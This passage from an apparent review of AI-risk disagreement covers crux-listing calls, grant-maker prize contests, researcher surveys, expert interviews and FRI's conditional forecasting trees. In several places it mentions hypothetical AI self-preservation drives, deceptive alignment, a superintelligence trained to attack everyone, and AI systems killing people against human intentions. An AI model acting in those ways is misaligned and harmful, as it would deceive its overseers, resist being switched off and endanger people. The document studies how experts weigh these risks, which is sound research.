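Englander's call, *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* (2024), went further than the earlier ones by encouraging people to give a probability for each crux and explain how it would shift their p(doom). He described the call as an informal substitute for a more careful project that he would probably never get around to. Of the seven people who replied, five named cruxes and two mainly pointed to their own related work, the taxonomy and Thibodeau's mosaic.

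Only one reply came close to what Englander had suggested. It listed six claims, each with a confidence level and a note on what would follow if the claim were wrong.

| Claim | Confidence | Effect if false |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five modest insights beyond current methods would fix most of what language models can't do | 85% | Strong AI arrives a few years later; the effect on risk depends on how the claim fails |
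| Successful training will keep relying on rich feedback, as in text prediction; learning from scratch with rare rewards will mostly fail | 90% | Risk rises a lot |
| The strongest models will remain easy to correct and won't seek catastrophe on their own | Just under 90% | Risk rises a lot |
| Turning models into agents is easy, and nobody has a good way to stop dangerous uses of models that anyone can download | 95% | Risk falls by at least half |
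| Computing power can replace some missing insights, and the hardware of 2040 will very likely be enough | 92% | A very late arrival becomes more likely |
| Nobody has a good plan for a period in which highly capable systems are widely available | 75% | Risk falls a lot |

The writer found the claims about training and about correctable models reassuring, so the writer's risk estimate would rise if they proved false. The claims about dangerous agents and the missing plan were reasons for worry. The remaining two mostly affect the writer's forecast of when strong AI will arrive, and if both proved false, the median date could move back by ten years or more. Englander's remark that some propositions matter mainly in combination applies here.

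Even this reply isn't enough to rank the six claims, because it omits the writer's own p(doom) and doesn't specify how much "a lot" is. If the writer's p(doom) were 20%, and either a way to stop dangerous agents or an easy solution to governance would cut it to 10%, the governance question would be worth about 0.017 bits and the question about agents about 0.003. The governance question would be worth more because the writer gives the governance claim a 25% chance of being false, and the claim about agents only 5%.

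Most of the cruxes in the replies were technical. The longest reply was about how AI systems will learn to handle situations far outside their training. Developers could build larger or better-designed models, or they could have models generate new training data, filter it for quality and train on it. The writer thought this choice largely determines whether a system's abilities will outrun its alignment. If a model generalizes far beyond a fixed body of text, contact with the world will correct its mistakes about physics, but nothing comparable will correct its mistakes about human values. If developers instead extend readable training data one step at a time, people can inspect each addition and intervene when something goes wrong.

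In the same reply, the writer also noted that an AI can practise mathematical proofs with little human help because a computer can check them. If learning human values takes much more supervision, a system that pursues a narrow goal such as solving mathematics may overtake one that people have worked to align. The writer expected human values to be about as easy to learn as human language, but gave no probability and didn't say how much a different answer would change the risk.

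Another writer named the questions of how people will design AGI and how well alignment through reinforcement learning (training with rewards) will generalise to new situations. The writer thought developers wouldn't use reinforcement learning to align AGI, though most people assume they will. Evidence that the technique generalises badly should therefore worry people who expect developers to use it much more than it worries the writer.

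Other technical cruxes were about the near future, such as how much better GPT-5 would be than GPT-4 and whether agents built on language models would soon become useful. The person who listed these also asked whether a tool that explains the behaviour of one generation of models would work on the next. The answer could change this person's mind about whether interpretability research is worth working on, but it may have little effect on their p(doom).

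The social cruxes were about whether people would act sensibly. One respondent would lower their estimate of the risk if someone discovered an alignment method that looked as if it would work on a superintelligence. A successful test would lower it further, as would a way for society to make everyone use the method. The respondent thought no existing proposal held up under a few minutes of human thought, so this resembles Mara's weapons question, where an unlikely event would cause a large update.

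The person who made the six claims told a story about governance. A country without nuclear weapons downloads a superintelligence and trains it to attack everyone else if the country is destroyed. A war then triggers the attack. The superintelligence is working as its designers intended, but it is still trying to kill everyone.

That story is also a definitional crux, because some people would say AI caused the catastrophe and others would say war did. Mowshowitz's list includes almost the same case among its unsettled definitions. One of Englander's respondents named two more definitional cruxes: what time window people have in mind, and whether alignment has succeeded if an AGI does what its makers want but the result is a disaster. People can settle such questions only by agreeing on wording.

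The call drew five substantive replies, enough to show that a concern exists but not how many people share it. All five respondents wrote on a forum whose readers already tend to find the subject worth their time. People who think it absurd have little reason to answer, so their objections may never appear. The length of an entry doesn't indicate its importance, since it may only reflect how much time the person had.

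Repetition across the lists is much weaker evidence of a topic's importance than the same answer from people who had worked separately, because these writers read one another. The speed of takeoff, for instance, appears in the 2012 list, the 2020 collection, Mowshowitz's list and Englander's examples. The taxonomy grew out of Mowshowitz's list, and Englander gave his readers six sample cruxes before they wrote their own.

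### Paying for a change of mind

The Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried a more direct method in September 2022. It published probabilities and offered prizes to anyone whose analysis moved them past set thresholds. The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who worked there and described them as odds at which he would be willing to bet either way.

| Proposition | Current position | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
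|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its potential through loss of control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

An analysis that moved one of the fund's probabilities to its threshold would win $500,000. For either of the first two propositions, moving the probability below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund also offered smaller prizes for essays that became the standard statement or critique of a position. Superforecasters would review some entries and could recommend prizes the fund had failed to award. The fund said a better answer could change how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars, so the thresholds were meant to mark changes in belief large enough to affect its grants.

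The thresholds defined what counted as a change of mind, but entrants still had to guess what would cause one. One person who had started writing said he felt stuck because he didn't know which beliefs the fund's conclusions depended on. He assumed that he and the fund had read most of the same arguments and that some other belief explained their different conclusions. Beckstead pointed him to a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, which divides the case for AI risk into premises and gives a probability for each. Beckstead had written that he would probably change his view if someone convinced him that those probabilities should be much higher or lower.

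Commenters also disputed the use of thresholds. If two essays each moved the fund halfway to a threshold, it was unclear who would be paid, although the fund said it might share credit. A writer with evidence on both sides had a reason to publish only one side. One commenter proposed paying per bit of information instead. Another replied that an update covering a tenth of the distance to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to a decision-maker. On the institute's measure of divergence, a move from 15% to 17% similarly scores about an eightieth of a move from 15% to 35%.

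Other comments were about who would enter. The fund hoped to attract experts who thought speculation about AI was silly and had never bothered to explain why. One commenter said these people would probably have a low opinion of the fund's reasoning and disagree with it on so many points that no single crux stood out. Others thought three months was too short for anyone who didn't already have an argument in mind. The fund also didn't promise to read every entry and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones.

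The contest never produced a result. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy, another large grant-maker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, took up the idea within weeks of the collapse. In November 2022, Schukraft (2022) promised in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that work published since 23 September would be eligible, so people who had begun an essay for the earlier prize could still use it.

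Open Philanthropy (2023) published the terms the following year, offering $225,000 across six prizes. Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were anonymous employees whose estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. The terms set no thresholds, and an essay could succeed by shifting a judge's estimate, by changing how a judge spread probability over the possible answers, or by identifying a crux that clarified which research to do next. Changes in the judges' beliefs counted for 67% of the decision and clearer concepts for 33%.

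The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the two first prizes of $50,000 went to an essay on financial markets by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, and to one on evolution by Quintin Pope, who had answered Thibodeau's call. The other four winners were Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen, Alex Bates and David Wheaton, who put the chance of deceptive alignment (a system only pretending to share its makers' aims) below 1% by default. All six essays leaned towards skepticism, and five were about the risk from AGI rather than its date.

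Halperin and his co-authors argued that interest rates showed investors weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years, so either the markets were wrong or such AI was not coming soon. Readers disagreed about the essay's value. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal, and another commenter thought it was obvious that markets weren't expecting AGI. A third thought the essay was useful because it tested something that seemed obvious, but doubted that interest rates would rise even if investors expected such AI.

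Pope's essay was about the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities may suddenly spread to new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. Human evolution is a common analogy for this, but Pope argued that humans' sudden gain in abilities came from features of evolution that AI training doesn't share. A critic replied that an argument about current training didn't settle the matter, because the worry is about systems at or above human level, which could reflect on the methods used to align them. Pope answered that he had also considered sudden gains from sources other than ordinary training.

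When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the organisation didn't have a single view. Speaking of the judges, he said he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their own position, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more skeptical than the judges. A prize didn't mean that the judges had come to agree with an essay. They rejected some of the winners' arguments and valued some essays for clearly stating a conclusion they thought wrong.

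Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind in one of the ways the rules described, and how. Mowshowitz complained that outsiders couldn't tell which points the judges found useful and which they rejected. That information would have helped other researchers more than the ranking did, especially since Schukraft thought a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

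Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a completed tournament in which participants had forecast existential risks and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called its results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. Open Philanthropy hadn't specifically funded the tournament when it ran, from June to October 2022, but that December it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

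## Surveys, interviews and recorded debates

Open calls and prizes attract people who already want to write about AI risk. Survey teams choose whom to ask, so they also hear from researchers who would never answer a forum post. But most teams have collected opinions or probabilities rather than reasons, so readers have to use correlations between answers to infer why researchers disagree.

### Two pictures of AI

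For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies (about 10%). Most of the people Field invited had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. Field defined AGI for participants as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

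Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field drew the statements from 42 interviews in which Vael Gates, in 2022, presented AI researchers with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, then reworded the top nine as statements of belief.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
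|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
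| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The last statement got the most agreement (the abstract rounds it to 78%), but it is weak evidence of worry, because a person can think researchers have a duty to consider a danger and still believe the danger is tiny. Since 43% of respondents also thought the risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

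Answers to several of the other statements were correlated. Respondents who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that people could always turn them off and that the risks were overstated. Those who expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives tended to think researchers should be concerned. Field calls these two views "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Respondents' views also varied with whether they wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, and those who thought nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8.

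A plausible crux is therefore whether advanced AI will have goals of its own. But the clusters group correlated beliefs, and Field didn't test whether the respondents divide into two camps. The correlations also can't show which belief supports which. Someone who became convinced that AIs would develop drives might still think people could switch them off, for example because they expect early systems to be weak.

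The comparison between professions is less reliable. Every average in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of 1/7, and every average in the industry column is a multiple of 1/14, so the groups probably had seven and fourteen members. One safety researcher switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would have moved that group's average by more than half a point.

Field attributes much of the skepticism to skeptics not having read the safety literature. Respondents rated their knowledge of four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract's statement that only 21% "had heard of" it doesn't match these results.) For scalable oversight, which covers methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard of it. Respondents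 also had gaps in ordinary machine learning, where 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a textbook topic.

Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", 15% thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Reading about safety may well make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers read about it for their work. About 26 respondents (23%) knew the term, so seven or eight safety researchers could account for a good part of the gap. The link between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was also weak, with a correlation of −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in answers. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most of them barely knew the theory that predicts them.

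### Whether arguments move people

Field also tested whether reading an argument would change respondents' answers. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an older essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a control because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

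Worry rose slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the lack of change as a sign that the two world views are robust. But the test could hardly have detected a modest effect, because only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, or about 22 per text.

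The optional comments help explain why people resisted. In two of the published comments, respondents objected to extrapolating from a graph. One pointed out that if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continued for ever, transistors would become impossibly small. A good reason to expect the trend in AI to continue might change that person's mind, but a more vivid story about the consequences probably wouldn't.

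Kestin and Soares saw some views change. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after, choosing from seven ranges of probability. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents stayed in the same range.

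The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

(One further person, who had heard nothing at all, moved up.)

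The gradient is what one would expect if people learn from new arguments and gain little from hearing familiar ones again. Before the event, familiarity made no clear difference to people's estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with better-informed people who worried more. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have given more weight to the counterarguments, such as the point that models trained on human writing may understand human goals better. That is a guess, since only two experts changed their estimates and respondents weren't asked which argument had affected them.

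The study has other limitations. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people rated their own expertise afterwards. The speaker was one of the investigators, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him even though their answers were anonymous. There was no comparison group. Neither this study nor Field's checked whether people still held their new views a week later.

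### Why two large surveys seem to disagree

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, deliberately did not ask for probabilities. The University College London (UCL) team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and ran the survey for a month in summer 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. The 5,318 who finished were 5.3% of those invited, and the team analysed 4,260 of them. Of those analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. They came from 92 countries, although the survey was only in English.

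The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and received 3,718 free-text answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer sorting them by hand after automated methods had worked badly. Each answer could go into up to three of the final 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, which O'Donovan and colleagues present as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate.

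The team counted existential risk (3%) separately from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). They illustrated the safety category with one person's answer that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety". The five categories add up to at most 12%, and less if some answers were in more than one. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% doesn't tell the full story. Even at 12%, most researchers were worried primarily about something else.

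Knowing what worries researchers most doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as their main worry, because misinformation is already here. The answers are therefore weak evidence of whether that researcher could be persuaded that the risk is 20% or zero.

The UCL survey contains one clue about why researchers differ. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Like Field's clusters, this suggests that beliefs about what AI will become influence how people judge its dangers. However, O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and "inevitable" sets no timeframe.

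O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that the best-known survey in the field was badly framed. The research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 20,000 people were invited and 2,778 responded (roughly 14%). In one question, the researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

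Several researchers criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part because he thought many questions were written from a "doomer" perspective. Some of the questions required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. His complaint is a fair reason not to quote the answers to those questions as overall risk estimates, but it doesn't apply to the question behind the 5% headline, which contains no such assumption.

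Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, regretted taking part because nobody had specified how AI would cause extinction. This is the most serious objection for anyone looking for cruxes. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so two answers of 5% may refer to quite different events. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain researchers are and treats them as if their expertise let them predict the future. Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done any careful analysis.

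Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she wrote that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate its rigour, perhaps partly because the published description of the 2022 round was so short. AI Impacts accepts that answers vary with the framing and treats them as rough signals.

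Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that senior people with crowded inboxes would ignore the invitation, as she had. Grace's team replied that they had contacted more people and covered more conferences than before, and that their checks for bias found similar response rates across most groups. They had also kept the invitation vague about the subject, so that strong views on extinction would be less likely to affect who answered. These precautions were sensible, but worried members of a group could still have been keener to answer than their colleagues, even if response rates were similar across groups. That doubt applies at least as much to the UCL survey and Field's, which had lower response rates.

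The critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both funders are linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has come to regard AI as a major threat. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people supposed. The other teams also had commitments. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the London survey, lists the British government's research funder and its Responsible AI programme as sponsors, and O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public. Field had support from a safety fellowship, and Soares leads an institute that campaigns on extinction. All four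 teams' findings fit their outlooks fairly well. Funding may influence which question a team asks, but readers can judge what the answers mean from the published wording.

Read that way, the two large surveys are compatible, because half of the researchers who answer a question about extinction may give it at least a 5% chance even if only a few percent call it their greatest worry. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has since reported on the 2024 round, and still focuses on how soon advanced AI will arrive and how good or bad the consequences may be.

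### What open questions draw out

People who already work on AI risk are much more likely to answer a survey about it. In 2020, 75 of 135 researchers in AI safety and governance (56%) answered a survey about how an AI catastrophe might happen, and they disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions about the probability of existential risk from AI to about 117 people, and 44 (38%) replied, also with very different estimates. The higher response rates make these results better evidence about people in the field, but few skeptics work there.

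McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI. Unlike the two surveys, the interviews let him follow up on answers. He asked whether and when human-level AI would arrive, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and which research would reduce the risk most. He also asked the experts to imagine that the safety community's work had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what that work had been.

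The experts disagreed more than McLean had expected. Seven thought the first human-level AI would be roughly an improved version of the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, while two explicitly rejected it. McLean warns against reading such counts as votes, because if seven people raised a view, the other ten may never have discussed it.

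The reasons people gave were more useful than the counts. Adam Gleave had doubts about language models because he was unsure whether skill at short tasks, such as solving a textbook problem, would carry over to long ones, such as writing the textbook. Daniel Filan recalled that people had once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and suspected they were now making the same mistake with language models. David Krueger thought the underlying problem was humanity's poor record of global cooperation and compared it to climate change. Better evidence about how language models learn might change Gleave's view of when human-level AI will come, but would do little to reassure Krueger.

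Some people also told McLean that his definition of human-level AI was a bad one and answered a question they preferred. Richard Ngo, for example, thought the important quantity was the length of task an AI could complete. He expected that by the time systems could work alone for a month, they would already have produced theoretical physics papers. A tick-box form would have recorded only a number, without the objection.

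McLean's interviews are limited because everybody he approached took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised the organisation. He calls the result his own qualitative interpretation. Gates's earlier interviews covered a wider range of views because they included researchers outside the safety community. Field's nine statements show how many objections can come up in a conversation about the standard arguments.

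None of the questions that Field, O'Donovan and colleagues, Kestin and Soares, or McLean report asks respondents directly what would change their minds, and neither do Bensinger's two questions. Researchers have had to infer the answer from correlations, changes after a talk, or reasons people happened to mention. None of these studies collected the three probabilities that a value-of-information calculation needs, but the Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants for all three. If a researcher says that AGI is too far away to worry about, only a further question would show whether an earlier date would double their estimate of the risk or leave it unchanged.

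### Tracing disagreements in recorded arguments

Another approach is to analyse the arguments people have already made about AI in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) does this with the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests have included many well-known AI researchers. The paper's latest version, from September 2026, covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

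Language models did most of the analysis. Two models separately summarised each guest's views on AI's effects and broke them into conclusions and supporting premises. A third compared the results and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. They also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed. This produced 1,943 conclusions, including 209 about existential risk. The models labelled 87 of those optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral.

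Koçak and colleagues then had the models compare each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. For these pairs, the models looked for the conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved. The researchers compared how often each type of root disagreement occurred with how often each type of premise appeared in the arguments, to find where the two sides disagreed more than chance would suggest.

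| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | about 5.5% | about 4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk were about causes or forecasts, and only a ninth were about values. But in arguments about whether AI companions are good for people, value judgements made up about a third of the disagreement, though the sample was small.

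Yann LeCun, for example, thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, while Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about whether many well-behaved AIs could limit the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance. A smaller disagreement is about whether past technologies, for which people eventually found countermeasures, are a good guide. The models classified four other disagreements as consequences of the first.

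These look like double cruxes, but Koçak and colleagues test for logical consistency, and neither man has said what he would conclude if he lost the argument about gradual progress. LeCun might find another reason for optimism. Speakers' private reasoning may also differ from the case they make to a large audience, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about it.

One objection is that people rarely state their values, so an analysis of transcripts would miss conflicts over them. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models also recovered unstated premises, which included over 40% of all the value judgements they recorded. They add that Rosenberg and colleagues, whose opposing experts argued for weeks, also found that differences in values explained little. The second reply is stronger, because a model may fill gaps in two speakers' arguments with the most ordinary value available, making the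 speakers appear to share it.

Humans checked only part of the process. Two doctoral students reviewed the arguments that language models had extracted from 30 summaries, which language models had also written. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. After the researchers improved the system, the students reviewed arguments from the same 30 summaries, and both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. The labels in the table depend on later steps, in which models decided where two arguments clashed and what kind of premise was involved. For those steps, Koçak and colleagues report how often the models agreed with one another, which is weaker evidence because models can make the same mistake.

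Forum posts are a more direct source because some writers state what would change their minds. The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public evaluations of research, has collected such statements from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its first entries came from what it calls a "deep research scan" of posts from April 2023 to April 2026, but it doesn't explain the method further. It has concentrated on the last two years of that period and added the first year as an extension. Each entry gives the post's author and date, what the writer was unsure about or what would change their mind, and how explicitly they said so.

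People add entries to the collection by hand, and readers can suggest posts or comment on existing entries. The Unjournal doesn't report using a second reviewer, measuring agreement between reviewers, or asking the writers whether their entries represent them fairly. It also ranks entries by how well they suit its own work of evaluating research, so a high rank is weak evidence that the answer would change the writer's mind. The collection isn't limited to AI risk, but it could still save a researcher much searching. Because each entry has a named author and a date, someone could also ask the writers whether they changed their minds when the condition was met.

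## Interviews that produce forecasting questions

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people directly what would change their minds, in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and was published as *Conditional Trees* in August 2024. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people about events that would shift their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into forecasting questions, then asked forecasters and experts to rate some of those questions.

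Until then, forecasting researchers had put much more effort into finding accurate forecasters than into choosing what to forecast. When the institute prepared its 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts commented informally on a draft list of questions. McCaslin and colleagues think the comments improved the list but didn't show which questions were most informative.

### An hour with each expert

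Of the 24 interviewees, 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters. Each spoke to one researcher for about an hour. The interviewer first explained the method and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the project's most valuable questions. The interviewee then estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Some were reluctant, and the interviewers pressed them for a rough figure.

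Next the interviewer named a date, usually 2030, and asked what could happen by then that would most raise this probability. Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's judgement. After five or ten minutes the interviewer read back the list of events. The interviewee chose the best one, or combined several, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They repeated this for two later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, so that the interviewee described a path of increasingly strong warnings.

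In one path, for example, AI systems shut many people out of an important administrative service by 2030, as a blacklist does, and the response is weak. By 2050, AI systems that control things in the physical world have killed people, and policymakers have again done too little. By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI.

The researchers adjusted this procedure as they went. Because some interviewees expected advanced AI so soon that 2050 and 2070 were of little use, the interviewers began letting people choose their own dates. They also asked some people whose initial estimates were very high to name events that would lower them.

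Several experts said the format made them think in new ways. But interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than likelier, duller ones. A few, mostly older professors, wouldn't keep to the format, and the researchers sometimes couldn't turn their answers into questions.

On average, an event the experts named would have multiplied their estimate by 1.89. That figure doesn't measure how informative the events were, because the interviewers didn't ask how likely each one was, which they regret. For someone who starts at 10%, an event that would raise her estimate by that factor has about 1.3% of the maximum VOI if she thinks it 10% likely, and about 5% if she thinks it 30% likely.

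The choice of interviewees also affected the results. The researchers started with people suggested by their funder, Open Philanthropy, and their own contacts, then followed up further recommendations. They wanted people who expected powerful AI early and late, and people who thought the risk high and low. They found many worried experts, including 13 who put the chance of extinction above 10%, but only one who put it below 1%. The median expert in the 2022 tournament had said 3%. The researchers included the three superforecasters to add some skeptics. Since the interviewers also asked mainly for bad news, the resulting list of questions is a much better guide to what would alarm people than to what would reassure them.

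### From 75 questions to a short list

A writing team turned the interviewees' ideas into questions with written rules for settling them. The published list has 75 entries, 15 of which are still rough ideas without such rules. The entries cover a wide range of subjects, including AI "cults" with tens of thousands of followers, the collapse of trust in institutions, and the election of a US president who believes extreme conspiracy theories.

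The 75 questions were too many to forecast carefully, so the researchers first collected quick judgements. Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction at about 1% or less, spent roughly a minute on each question. Five of the researchers' colleagues and collaborators, who had dealt with concerned experts at length, ranked the questions on those experts' behalf.

The researchers then chose 13 questions for longer study. They took the ones that either side had rated highly and some that seemed likely to narrow the disagreement between them. They also included two questions picked at random from the bottom half, as a check on the filter, and two popular questions from forecasting platforms. A follow-up survey later added two interview questions that had failed the filter and eight more from the platforms. In all, 13 interview questions and 10 platform questions received careful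 ratings.

The filter was unreliable. For questions about events by 2030, the superforecasters' quick ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with their careful ratings two months later. One question was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, would double every two years until 2030. Every superforecaster's quick answers gave it a value of zero, yet it finished second among the 2030 questions. For later dates the correlation was 0.99, but probably mostly because a single respondent rated one question very highly in both rounds.

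The stand-ins were no better at predicting the experts' views of the 2030 questions. Their rankings tended to be the reverse of the real experts' ratings, and the experts gave their second-highest rating to a question picked at random from the bottom half. The stand-ins did moderately well on questions about later dates. Sixty-two of the 75 questions never received a careful rating, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that many of the discarded 2030 questions might have scored better than those they kept.

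The question with the highest final score had failed the filter. It asked whether AI systems would kill more than a million people by 2050, against human intentions, with a global response that did little to prevent a repeat. In the quick round it had the highest average among the later questions, but the researchers ranked questions by the median, which a single very high rating barely affects. It was considered again only because they added it to the follow-up survey.

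### The scores

The eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven concerned experts took a shorter survey of three or six questions chosen at random, so each question had only four to six expert ratings. The superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.25% and the experts' was 16.8%. The table gives each group's average probability that the event will happen, followed by the average percentage of maximum VOI.

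| Question (shortened) | By | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: value | Experts: chance | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
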